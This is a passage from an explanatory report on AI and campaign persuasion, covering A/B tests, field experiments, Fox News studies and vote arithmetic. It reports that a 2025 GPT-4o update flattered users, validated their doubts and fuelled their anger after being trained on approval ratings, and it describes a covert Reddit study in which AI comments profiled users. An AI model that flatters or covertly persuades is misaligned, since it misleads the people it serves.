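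The contest rules further slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't copy and paste and had to wait for their partner's reply before they started typing. A volunteer who texts voters for a real campaign can paste in prepared paragraphs, and debaters who had spent eight hours on research would presumably have had some good ones ready.

The humans were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or a local doctor starts with trust that neither a debater nor a chatbot has. Debaters train to impress judges under formal rules, and canvassers learn to persuade face to face, so they may not be the best at the task being tested, although Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the contest as a victory over the best humans anyone could find. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes typical professionals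 from the most persuasive people, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person. No experiment has compared an AI with someone like that in the setting where they excel.

Finally, all of these studies paid their participants. The opinion conversations in the British contest lasted a median of 14 minutes, which Stafford suspects is more sincere attention than most people give to opposing views in daily life. An advertisement needs much less attention. Someone who would watch a 43-second video but close a chat window after the first message can be persuaded only by the video, even if the chatbot is more persuasive to people who stay.

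## What can A/B tests by campaigns and companies measure?

In the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to view a message or take part in a conversation. Campaigns and companies also test messages, often on people who don't know they're in a test, and call most of these tests A/B tests. The name covers three practices that measure different things.

| Practice | Who is assigned | What is counted | What the result can show |
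| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey test of advertisements | Recruited respondents, at random, to one advertisement or an unrelated video | Stated opinion or vote intention straight afterwards | How far watching the advertisement moves stated opinions |
| Split test on an advertising platform | Users, at random, to the version they may see; an algorithm decides who actually sees it | Clicks, sign-ups or purchases | Which version does better with the audience the algorithm finds for it |
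| Product test | Some of the product's live users, ideally at random | Ratings, preferences and use | Which version people like or use more |

Of the three, only the survey test normally asks people what they think about the issue or candidate.

### What 617 campaign advertisements showed

The best public evidence on survey tests comes from Swayable, a company that US campaigns hire to test their videos. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 Swayable experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, covering 617 advertisements from 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns and about half a million respondents. Campaigns usually keep such results private or release only the flattering ones, but Swayable shared every test of a candidate video, regardless of the result. Four of the paper's eight authors have a financial interest in the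 company.

Respondents watched either one of the campaign's videos or a public service announcement on a subject such as smoking. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted these ratings to a 0–100 scale.

| Elections | Typical number of people per advertisement | Average effect (points) | Spread of true effects (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
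| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The spread is a standard deviation. Even identical advertisements would get different results by chance. Researchers can calculate the size of this chance variation from the number of respondents, and any variation beyond it reflects real differences between the advertisements. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 spread from the 1.5 points given in the article's text to 1.4.

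These differences are small in absolute terms, but the spread is about half the average effect. An advertisement is therefore often 50% better or worse than average, which matters to a campaign that will show it to millions of people.

Picking the better advertisements in advance is hard. Research assistants coded each video for features that academics or campaign professionals expect to matter, such as its tone, who delivers the message, what emotion it appeals to and whether it gives new facts. Hewitt and colleagues had 39 opportunities to find a feature that clearly predicted success in every set of elections where they tested it, and the only one they found was that pushier advertisements did more for candidates' popularity, though not for vote intention, in both sets of 2020 races. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote intention,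 depending on the election (39% is also a corrected figure; the article said 32%).

A weak general rule could still exist, because a feature that adds a tenth of a point is very hard to detect when true effects differ by only half a point or so. But a campaign would gain little from knowing such a rule. The result also fits the earlier finding that political professionals predict winning messages little better than chance.

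Testing is worth paying for when nobody can predict which advertisement will work best. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that spends $15,000 to make each advertisement, $2.50 per test respondent and $200 on airtime for each vote gained. Its best strategy was to spend 10–13% of its media budget on making and testing alternatives. Testing helped more when the campaign had a larger budget. It added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that airtime alone would gain with $1 million, and 15,197 to the 25,000 that airtime alone would gain with $5 million.

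The simulation assumes that when advertisements run outside the survey, the differences between their effects shrink in the same proportion as their average effect. As far as the researchers know, nobody has tested this assumption. It would be wrong if, for example, people soonest forget the advertisements that have the largest immediate effects.

AI could make advertisements cheaper to produce. Making one costs $15,000, while testing it on 450 people costs about $1,100. A campaign that could generate a usable video for a few hundred dollars would have reason to test many more.

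### Why the winning advertisement disappoints

The winner's curse also applies to testing many versions, because luck partly determines which one scores highest. Suppose a campaign tests 20 advertisements whose true effects average 2 points, with a spread of 1, and measures each with a standard error of 2. With the standard deviation of 30 used earlier, that standard error requires about 450 people per group, roughly the size of the 2018 tests.

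The measured effects vary both because the advertisements differ and because of chance, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to have an effect of about

2 + 1.87 × 2.24 ≈ 6.2 points

But real differences make up only 1² ÷ (1² + 2²), or one fifth, of the variation in the measurements. On average, only a fifth of the winner's 4.2-point lead over the average advertisement is real, so its true effect is about

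2 + 4.2 ÷ 5 ≈ 2.8 points

The campaign was still right to run the test, because 2.8 points is 40% more than it would get by choosing at random, but it would be wrong to expect 6.2 points. It can get a more accurate estimate by testing the winner again on new people or by shrinking the original estimate, as in the calculation above.

| People per group | Standard error | Winner's apparent effect | Winner's true effect |
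| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 450 | 2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,800 | 1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 7,200 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Real tests can be noisier than this relative to the differences they are meant to detect. In the 2020 presidential tests, about 717 people saw each advertisement. Even if adjusting for party and other survey answers reduced the standard deviation to 18 points, chance would typically move an advertisement's average by about 0.7 points, twice the true spread between advertisements.

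The number of versions tested also affects how much a test overstates the winner's effect. With 450 people per group, the best of 100 advertisements would appear to have an effect of 7.6 points, but its true effect would be 3.1. The best of five would appear to have an effect of 4.6 points, with a true effect of 2.5. If an AI wrote the 100 and a human team wrote the five, the AI would appear to lead by 3 points. Its true lead would be 0.6 points, all of it due to having more attempts.

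### When an algorithm chooses the audience

An advantage of testing on Facebook or Google is that people see the advertisements in ordinary life. But random assignment there determines only which version a person is eligible to see. The platform then auctions each advertising space, and the outcome depends partly on how likely its algorithm estimates the person is to respond. Two versions can therefore reach different kinds of people, a problem known as divergent delivery.

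Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe a test they ran in 2018 to recruit staff for the city of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads about a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads about a patrol officer. Advertisers could correct for that modest imbalance, but the algorithm also uses a lot of information that the platform doesn't share with them, and they can't correct for the hidden differences between audiences that result.

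In the worst case, the better advertisement loses the A/B test. Braun and Schwartz imagine an audience of "poets" and "quants", and two advertisements, one based on words and the other on numbers. The effects in this table are in arbitrary units.

| | Words advertisement | Numbers advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants among the people who see it | 42% | 74% |
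| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |

The words advertisement works better on both groups. It gets the lower score because the algorithm shows the numbers advertisement mostly to quants, who respond more to either advertisement. If 57% of each audience were quants, the words advertisement would score 23 and the numbers advertisement 20. A campaign that compared an AI-written advertisement with a human-written one on Facebook could get the wrong answer for the same reason.

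In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. Across 181,890 A/B tests, they compared the audiences of the different versions on dozens of characteristics. A quarter of the differences were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance alone.

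Meta also offers "lift tests", which have a control group. When a user in that group is about to see the advertisement, Meta shows the next one in the auction instead. In 3,204 of these tests, the users in the two groups differed no more than chance would predict. A lift test can therefore show what an advertisement achieved among the people it reached. Comparing the lift of two advertisements still has the original problem, because each may have reached a different audience.

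Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser who will later use the same algorithm wants to know how each version performs with the audience the algorithm finds for it. That's a fair reason to use the tests when buying ads, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which message is more persuasive.

They also suggest reducing the problem by giving both versions identical budgets, audiences and placements, and by setting the system to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking clicks or sales. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria. Those three showed no imbalance, and neither did a test that one of the researchers had set up this way, but the researchers advise against treating any such result as definitive. Academics have increasingly used these tools to study consumers. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues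 (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, warn that such studies do not assign advertisements to people truly at random.

Even a perfectly balanced A/B test usually counts clicks rather than changes of opinion. People may click on a claim about the minimum wage because it angers them or because they already agree with it, and someone whose mind it changes may scroll past without clicking.

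### What approval leaves out

Companies that run chatbots can give different users different versions of the model and compare what happens over many conversations. The tests they have described measure whether people like the product, but the same method would, in principle, be a very good way to study persuasion.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it had passed the company's checks. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update.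 Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results.

The update also trained the model on the same kind of approval, by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A model that learns to win approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, so the test was poorly suited to catching the problem. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

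These ratings could not measure how the model changed people's beliefs. If a user suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her and the chatbot agrees, she may give the reply a thumbs-up and become more certain. A chatbot that talked her out of the idea would have changed her mind more, but she might have given it a thumbs-down. To measure persuasion, the company would have to ask random samples of users of each version what they believe, preferably weeks later. With so many users, it could detect very small effects, including the gradual influence that Altman worried about.

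### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers sometimes test AI persuasion on platforms they don't run. From November 2024 to March 2025, one team posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, for a study that the University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved. People in the community post opinions for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

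*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary of its results, describes three versions of the AI. One saw only the post. Another also received a second AI's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third was a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account published it, typically after about 15 minutes.

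| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| AI with personal information | 18% (13 to 25) |
| AI with the post only | 17% (12 to 23) |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human users | 3% (2 to 3) |

The team randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions, so the comparison between them is a real experiment. It shows no sign that personal information helped much, which is consistent with the small benefit Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Training on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive.

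The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, which weakens their most striking claim, that the AI did three to six times as well as people. Human users choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, and many of their comments are probably quick remarks. The AI answered only posts that had been filtered to suit its knowledge, and it made a full attempt at each one. The team checked that replying quickly didn't explain the gap. It also compared the AI with individual users, and the version given personal information ranked above 98% of the most experienced ones. This makes the AI's success harder to attribute to low effort by human commenters, but those users had still chosen their own posts.

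Another weakness is that the analysis covers only the 478 posts that weren't deleted, out of 1,061 that the AI commented on. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their post, the success rates are too high. Deltas are also public, and the community encourages people to give them. A delta is better evidence of a change of mind than a click is, but it doesn't show how far the person's opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

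Because the study was secret, the posters had no reason to try to please a researcher, as participants in a laboratory experiment might. According to the team, nobody in the community suggested that the comments came from an AI. But the secrecy also meant that people who wanted to discuss their opinions with other people became subjects without agreeing to it, and in one version an AI profiled them first. A team member read every comment before it was posted, to keep out harmful content, and the team planned to tell the community after the experiment, but neither step replaces consent.

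Researchers can tell people they are in a study without revealing that it tries to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which voters signed up for an AI platform and were paid to use it. This design lets participants consent to being studied but makes the experiment somewhat less realistic. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand.

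### Campaign texts before the 2026 midterms

American campaigns don't need voters to sign up. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI to text voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used it in his campaign, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". The systems record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds.

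A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, as a Republican strategist explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). In the Wisconsin Supreme Court race described earlier, the texts went to voters the organisers had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio saw one message that introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". California and North Dakota require campaigns to reveal in the first message that a voter is talking to a machine.

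The companies report activity, such as how many people reply, and even these figures are hard to interpret. Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If each of its 2.5 million messages had gone to a different person, at least 125,000 people would have replied, but the firm counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It may have texted many people several times, or it may count only the longer exchanges as conversations. The responses might also include voters who only asked the campaign to stop.

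A campaign could test whether its texts persuade people by leaving a random part of its list untexted and surveying everyone later. But so few people reply to the texts that the effect would be hard to detect. In the earlier example, the conversations changed the opinions of only 0.125% of the people texted. By the sample-size formula above, detecting that effect would take about 2.5 million people per group, even if all of them answered the survey.

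Randomising after people reply would be far easier. The AI could argue for the candidate with half of them, and with the other half only answer questions about where and when to vote. Detecting an effect as large as the minimum-wage chatbot's 12.5 points takes about 250 people in each group, and the Wisconsin campaign had more than 10,000 conversations. The result would apply only to people who reply to campaign texts, but those are the people the AI talks to. Measuring actual votes is harder and requires the field experiments that political scientists have developed for other kinds of campaigning.

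Outsiders may never see such results. Vector Political's Marty Santalucia told NPR that candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce" and aren't sure how the public will react to the technology.

### When the test becomes the training

Every test also produces data for making the next message more persuasive. NPR reports that campaigns use texting systems to learn what each voter wants and shape later messages accordingly. If a campaign kept the openings that got the most replies, had an AI write variations on them and tested again, it would be running a simple training process.

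The effect of such a process depends on which outcome it optimizes. Optimizing for replies should produce texts that people answer, and optimizing for thumbs-up ratings helped produce a model that flattered users. Measured changes in opinion are the most direct signal of persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues used them to train the reward model that made small open models much more persuasive.

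A good signal doesn't guarantee progress. Neither the Reddit model trained on successful comments nor the British models trained to imitate persuasive conversations showed a clear gain. The winner's curse also applies in every round. If a campaign picks the top scorer of 20 each time and adds up the apparent gains, it will greatly overestimate how fast its messages are improving. A fresh test of the latest version against the original would show how much of the improvement is real.

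## How easily do voters change their minds in real campaigns?

For about two decades, political scientists have run experiments on how well canvassers, phone calls, mail and advertisements persuade voters. The results are a useful standard for judging AI because they come from real elections, in which voters also hear from the other side and have time to forget what they heard.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 US field experiments, including nine of their own. Most measured how one extra contact, such as a mailing or a conversation at the door, affected which candidate people supported.

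| Type of election and contact | Average effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| General election, last two months, earlier studies | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.6) |
| General election, last two months, personal contact, including the new studies | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.1 (−0.2 to 4.5) |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 (−2.5 to 1.4) |
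| Primary elections | 4.5 (−1.4 to 10.4) |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.0) |

The first row implies that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Kalla and Broockman call this essentially zero. But the interval is narrow mainly because of one very precise mail experiment, which gets about 70% of the weight if studies are weighted by precision in the usual way. Without it, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The evidence that mail has almost no effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence about other kinds of contact.

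The last two rows cover primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to decide. Only the ballot-measure average is clearly above zero, because the seven estimates from primaries vary too much to give a precise figure. Chatbots show the same pattern. Those in Massachusetts changed people's views on the psychedelics measure much more than other chatbots changed Americans' views on Harris and Trump.

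### Measuring persuasion at the door

Personal contact is the closest comparison for a chatbot. In the eight earlier studies of personal contact near an election, the average effect was minus 2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the studies could easily have missed a useful effect. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a group affiliated with the American trade union federation AFL-CIO.

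Working America invited voters by mail to take an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, which made it harder for them to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then called on the people who had answered, using either a persuasive script or one on an unrelated subject. The scripts were identical until the canvasser had confirmed who was at the door. The researchers then surveyed everyone the canvassers had reached. Many people never come to the door, and this design excludes them from both groups so that they don't dilute the measured effect.

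The estimated average effect is 0.6 points, but the true effect could be as high as 1.7. At 1.7 points, a campaign that talked to 200,000 people would gain about 3,300 supporters, and each one won from the opponent would change the margin by two votes. That could decide a close race, but it would take an enormous number of conversations.

Poor canvassing doesn't seem to explain the small effects. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016.

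Chatbots have not clearly done better than canvassers in a presidential race. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots each changed the share choosing Harris by about 1.5 percentage points, if both were equally effective. That is within the interval for canvassers' estimated effect, even though the researchers asked about voting immediately after the chat.

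### When campaigns did persuade people

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions to the pattern of tiny effects in general elections. The first is contact long before election day. Four studies measured its effect immediately and again later, and three of them also tested the same kind of contact close to the election.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured immediately (points) | Early contact, measured later (points) | Late contact (points) |
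| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Early contact worked at first in all four, but most or all of the effect had disappeared by the later survey. The evidence that late contact has no effect even at first is weaker, because the standard errors in the last column are about 2 points and the late effect is clearly smaller than the early one only in Ohio.

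Kalla and Broockman's explanation resembles Zaller's theory of how people answer surveys. Early in a campaign, a message can bring up something voters haven't been thinking about. By autumn, the news and both campaigns have already raised the main arguments, and the party label outweighs most of them. An experiment in a quiet month could therefore overstate how persuasive a human or an AI would be in October.

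The other exception occurred when a candidate had an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find voters who would care. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supports abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it. Many of them didn't know that the Republican senator did not consistently side with them. The mailing changed the vote choice of about 4% of recipients, with an interval of 1 to 7%.

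In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. An early experiment suggested that the flyers won over black voters but put off white ones, so the group stopped visiting many white voters. Kalla and Broockman say in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates* that choosing whom to visit in this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race.

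Those gains are less certain than the experimental results, because the researchers estimated them by following voters' opinions over time, without random assignment. Some of the successes may also be due to chance. Two of the 29 estimates behind the first row of the table were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

A chatbot could make the Oregon approach cheaper because it can ask about a voter's views and choose an argument in the same conversation. It would first have to get the voter to reply, though.

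### Party loyalty or prior knowledge?

Voters may be hard to persuade because they reject whatever conflicts with their party loyalty, or because they already know so much about the candidates that one more fact makes little difference. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested these explanations in four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election.

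Voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, who had been in the news daily for four years. If what voters already know limits persuasion, messages about Biden should have larger effects. *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* found that they did, as Kalla explained to Grossmann (2022). Positive and negative messages about Biden moved the gap between the candidates by about 4 points, and those about Trump moved it by about 1.5. A 4-point change in the gap is equivalent to 2% of people switching candidates.

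Pro-Biden messages also won over some Republicans, including some with strong party ties, which is hard to explain if loyalty makes people ignore the other side. But how well voters knew each candidate may not be the only explanation. People also felt more strongly about Trump, which might have made their opinions of him harder to change. Comparing messages about the same candidate is a better test, and in those comparisons specific messages worked better than vague ones.

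The two explanations also overlap, because a party label is information. Someone who learns only that a candidate is a Democrat can already guess most of her positions. Kalla warned against using the size of these effects to predict effects in a real campaign, since people answered just after reading the messages.

If voters' prior knowledge is the main obstacle to persuasion, a chatbot that can produce dozens of facts should have its largest advantage with little-known candidates and unfamiliar issues.

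Some attitudes can change for longer. In a 2016 experiment by Broockman and Kalla, *Durably reducing transphobia*, canvassers held conversations of about ten minutes in which they asked people to recall being judged for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Prejudice was still lower three months later. The canvassers were using a form of deep canvassing, and chatbots told to use that strategy were less persuasive than chatbots simply told to persuade. The experiment measured attitudes toward a group of people, not a candidate, so it doesn't show that such conversations would win votes in a general election.

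### What happened when Fox News arrived

Experiments with one conversation or one mailing can't show how years of exposure affect voters. To study that, economists have used the spread of Fox News, a conservative television channel that launched in October 1996. Local cable companies had little room for new channels and made deals with Fox at different times, so one town might get the channel years before its neighbour.

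In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had gained Fox News than in similar towns that had not. They estimated the national effect at about 200,000 votes, probably enough to decide the close 2000 election.

This natural experiment assumes that cable companies did not add Fox News first in towns that were already becoming more Republican. If they had, the channel would get credit for a trend it did not cause. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked earlier elections and found no such trend between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996.

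Most people in these towns didn't watch the channel, so its effect on viewers must have been much larger than half a point. The persuasion rate estimates what share of the people who received a message, and were not already convinced, changed their behaviour because of it:

persuasion rate = rise in vote share ÷ rise in exposure ÷ share not already convinced

Suppose half of the people in an area already support a party when a new channel arrives. The channel's arrival raises the share of people who watch it by 20 percentage points and the party's vote share by 1 point. The persuasion rate is then 0.01 ÷ 0.20 ÷ 0.5 = 10%.

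DellaVigna and Kaplan used a version of this formula that also allows for people who start voting. Their answer depended heavily on what counts as watching:

| Definition of a viewer | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- |
| Said they had watched in the past week | 3–8% |
| Recorded at least half an hour in a week's viewing diary | 12–28% |

The effect on votes is the same in both rows, but the diary counts far fewer people as viewers, so the estimated effect per viewer is larger. Similarly, a chatbot's persuasion rate would look much higher if researchers counted only people who had long conversations with it than if they counted everyone who had tried it once.

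The original data also contained errors. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group actually had Fox News on cable by 2000. Correcting this reduced the estimated effect to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look too small, so the fall suggests that the errors were not entirely random.

### Channel numbers as a lottery

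By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. People watch low-numbered channels more, and a new channel often got whichever number was free when it joined the local system.

Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among people who watched more because of the lower number, the extra viewing raised the Republican vote by about 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from nearly zero to 0.6. When the researchers compared only places within the same county, the estimate was similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

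The method would fail if cable companies gave Fox News lower channel numbers in places that were friendlier to Republicans. Fox's number was unrelated to Republican voting and donations in 1996, before the channel could have influenced them. Satellite subscribers provide a better check because their channel list is the same nationwide. They didn't watch more Fox in places where its cable number was low, as they should have if that number reflected local tastes.

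Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose news and how the news changes their politics. In the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.3 points in 2008, after the channel's audience had roughly doubled and its coverage had moved to the right. The 2008 figure is far less certain than the 0.3 points because it relies on extrapolating from the effect of 2.5 extra minutes of viewing a week to an average of about an hour, and on assuming a particular way that influence builds up over the years.

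### Television advertisements on either side of a border

American campaigns buy most of their television advertising by media market, a group of counties that receive the same local stations. Neighbouring counties in the same state can belong to different markets, so their residents may see very different numbers of political advertisements. A county on the border between markets usually has a small share of its market's population and therefore little influence on how much a campaign spends in that market.

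Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared such neighbours in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Where the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares moved by about 0.5 percentage points, equivalent to about 0.25 points of the vote shifting from one candidate to the other. The persuasion rate was at most 1.1%.

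The comparison assumes that nothing else affecting votes changed at the border along with the advertising. But local news differs between markets, and a campaign might send more canvassers to places where it advertises more. Spenkuch and Toniatti removed the effect of permanent differences between counties, and got similar results in uncompetitive states, where campaigns have little reason to canvass. A change in local news coverage during a particular campaign would be harder to rule out.

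*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) applied the border method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. The study also tracked whether a county's votes changed when the balance of advertising did, assuming that they would otherwise have changed in the same way as votes elsewhere. An advertisement had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the House and the Senate as in presidential races. In races for less prominent state offices, such as attorney general, the effect was 10 to 19 times as large as in presidential races.

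The studies disagree about how advertising wins votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that it had almost no effect on total turnout but changed which party's supporters turned out. In Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, Spenkuch compares this pattern to local efforts to get a candidate's own supporters to the polls. Sides and colleagues found no consistent link between advertising and the relative turnout of Democrats and Republicans. They argue that if advertisements mainly brought out supporters, an advertisement for a senator would also help the party's candidate for governor, because those supporters would vote in both races. They saw little sign of this. Larger effects for obscure candidates would also be expected if advertisements persuade by giving people new information.

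That is good evidence of persuasion in lesser-known races. It doesn't rule out Spenkuch and Toniatti's explanation for presidential races, where persuasion is hardest and a small change in who votes could account for much of a small effect.

### Why contact seems to do less than media

The near-zero effects of campaign contact and the measurable effects of media are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

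One reason is that an experiment on a single contact tests only a small part of a campaign. If 22 extra advertisements add 0.25 points to a candidate's vote share, one advertisement adds about 0.01. Votes in an even race have a standard deviation of 50 points, so by the sample-size formula given earlier, an experiment would need about 630,000 people per group to detect the effect of all 22 advertisements and about 300 million per group to detect the effect of one. The average effect of contact is also too uncertain to rule out 0.25 points. Experiments on a single contact could therefore detect no effect even if a whole campaign moved enough votes to win a close election, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge.

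Media exposure also lasts longer. In Texas, the effect of the television advertisements disappeared within a week or two, but Fox News broadcast every day for years and could renew its influence before that faded. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the channel's effect was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. It should have shrunk if viewers had only needed time to learn that the channel leaned right and discount what it said.

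Opponents' replies, often blamed for small campaign effects, can't explain the results of the contact experiments, because an opponent doesn't know which voters a researcher has assigned to the control group and so can't reply only to the others. Competition may still reduce the effect of each message. Fox News, for example, had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. Television advertising can also appear useless when both sides buy equal amounts, even if each side would lose votes by stopping. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that studies which isolate one part of a campaign probably overstate its effect, because real voters meet every part at once and have strong party loyalties by election day.

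Vote shares can change without anyone changing their mind. If 1,000 people vote and split evenly, and a channel then brings out 20 more Republicans, the Republican share rises from 50% to about 51%. Fox News raised turnout, and part of its effect seems to have come from bringing out conservatives in Democratic areas. *The Fox News Effect* also converts several turnout experiments into persuasion rates, and finds that canvassing and phone calls got between 4% and 26% of the non-voters they reached to vote. Canvassing can therefore be quite good at getting people to the polls, even though it rarely changes their choice of president.

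But longer exposure doesn't guarantee a large effect on turnout. In 2020, a campaign spent $8.9 million on eight months of social media advertising against Trump, in a randomised experiment with 2 million voters in five closely contested states. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports no average effect on turnout, although the effect seemed to vary with how likely people were to support Trump.

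A chatbot that texts a voter once in October is most like a canvasser, and the contact experiments give good reason to expect it to have little effect in a presidential race. The Fox News studies are a better guide to the gradual influence that Altman worried about, because an assistant that someone consults every day for years is more like a news channel.

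## How much of an effect measured in a survey would reach the ballot box?

An experiment can show that a chatbot moves its participants by 12 points, but a campaign wants to know how many votes it would gain. Multiplying four numbers gives a rough answer:

change in the electorate = share reached × measured effect × share surviving × net one-sidedness

The share reached is the proportion of voters who have the conversation. The share surviving is the fraction of the measured effect that remains after the conversation moves from a paid survey to ordinary life and time passes before election day. Net one-sidedness is the fraction of the gain that the other side's persuasion doesn't cancel. It is 1 if nobody argues back and 0 if the opponents win over as many voters as the campaign does.

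In the earlier example, the minimum-wage campaign reached 1% of the million people it texted and changed the opinions of 12.5% of those it reached. If a fifth of that effect lasts until the vote and the employers' chatbot cancels half of what remains, the change is 0.01 × 12.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0125 percentage points, or 125 people in a million, which is a thousandth of the effect measured in the survey.

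Researchers know the measured effect much better than the other three numbers, and errors in those three multiply. If each true value could be half or double its estimate, the final estimate could be eight times too high or too low. All four numbers also have to describe the same people, because the people who are easiest to reach are often harder to persuade than the average survey participant.

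### The price of a persuaded voter

In May 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated every factor in this product except rival persuasion. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In December 2024, participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees or watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 steps on a five-step scale, and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained. In about half of the chats, Claude introduced itself as Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, which made no detectable difference.

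The March 2025 experiment, which found a chatbot and a campaign advertisement about equally persuasive on the minimum wage, also covered two other issues. They were about equally persuasive on college fees too (20 percentage points against 19). The advertisement was more persuasive on letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as (10 points against 6).

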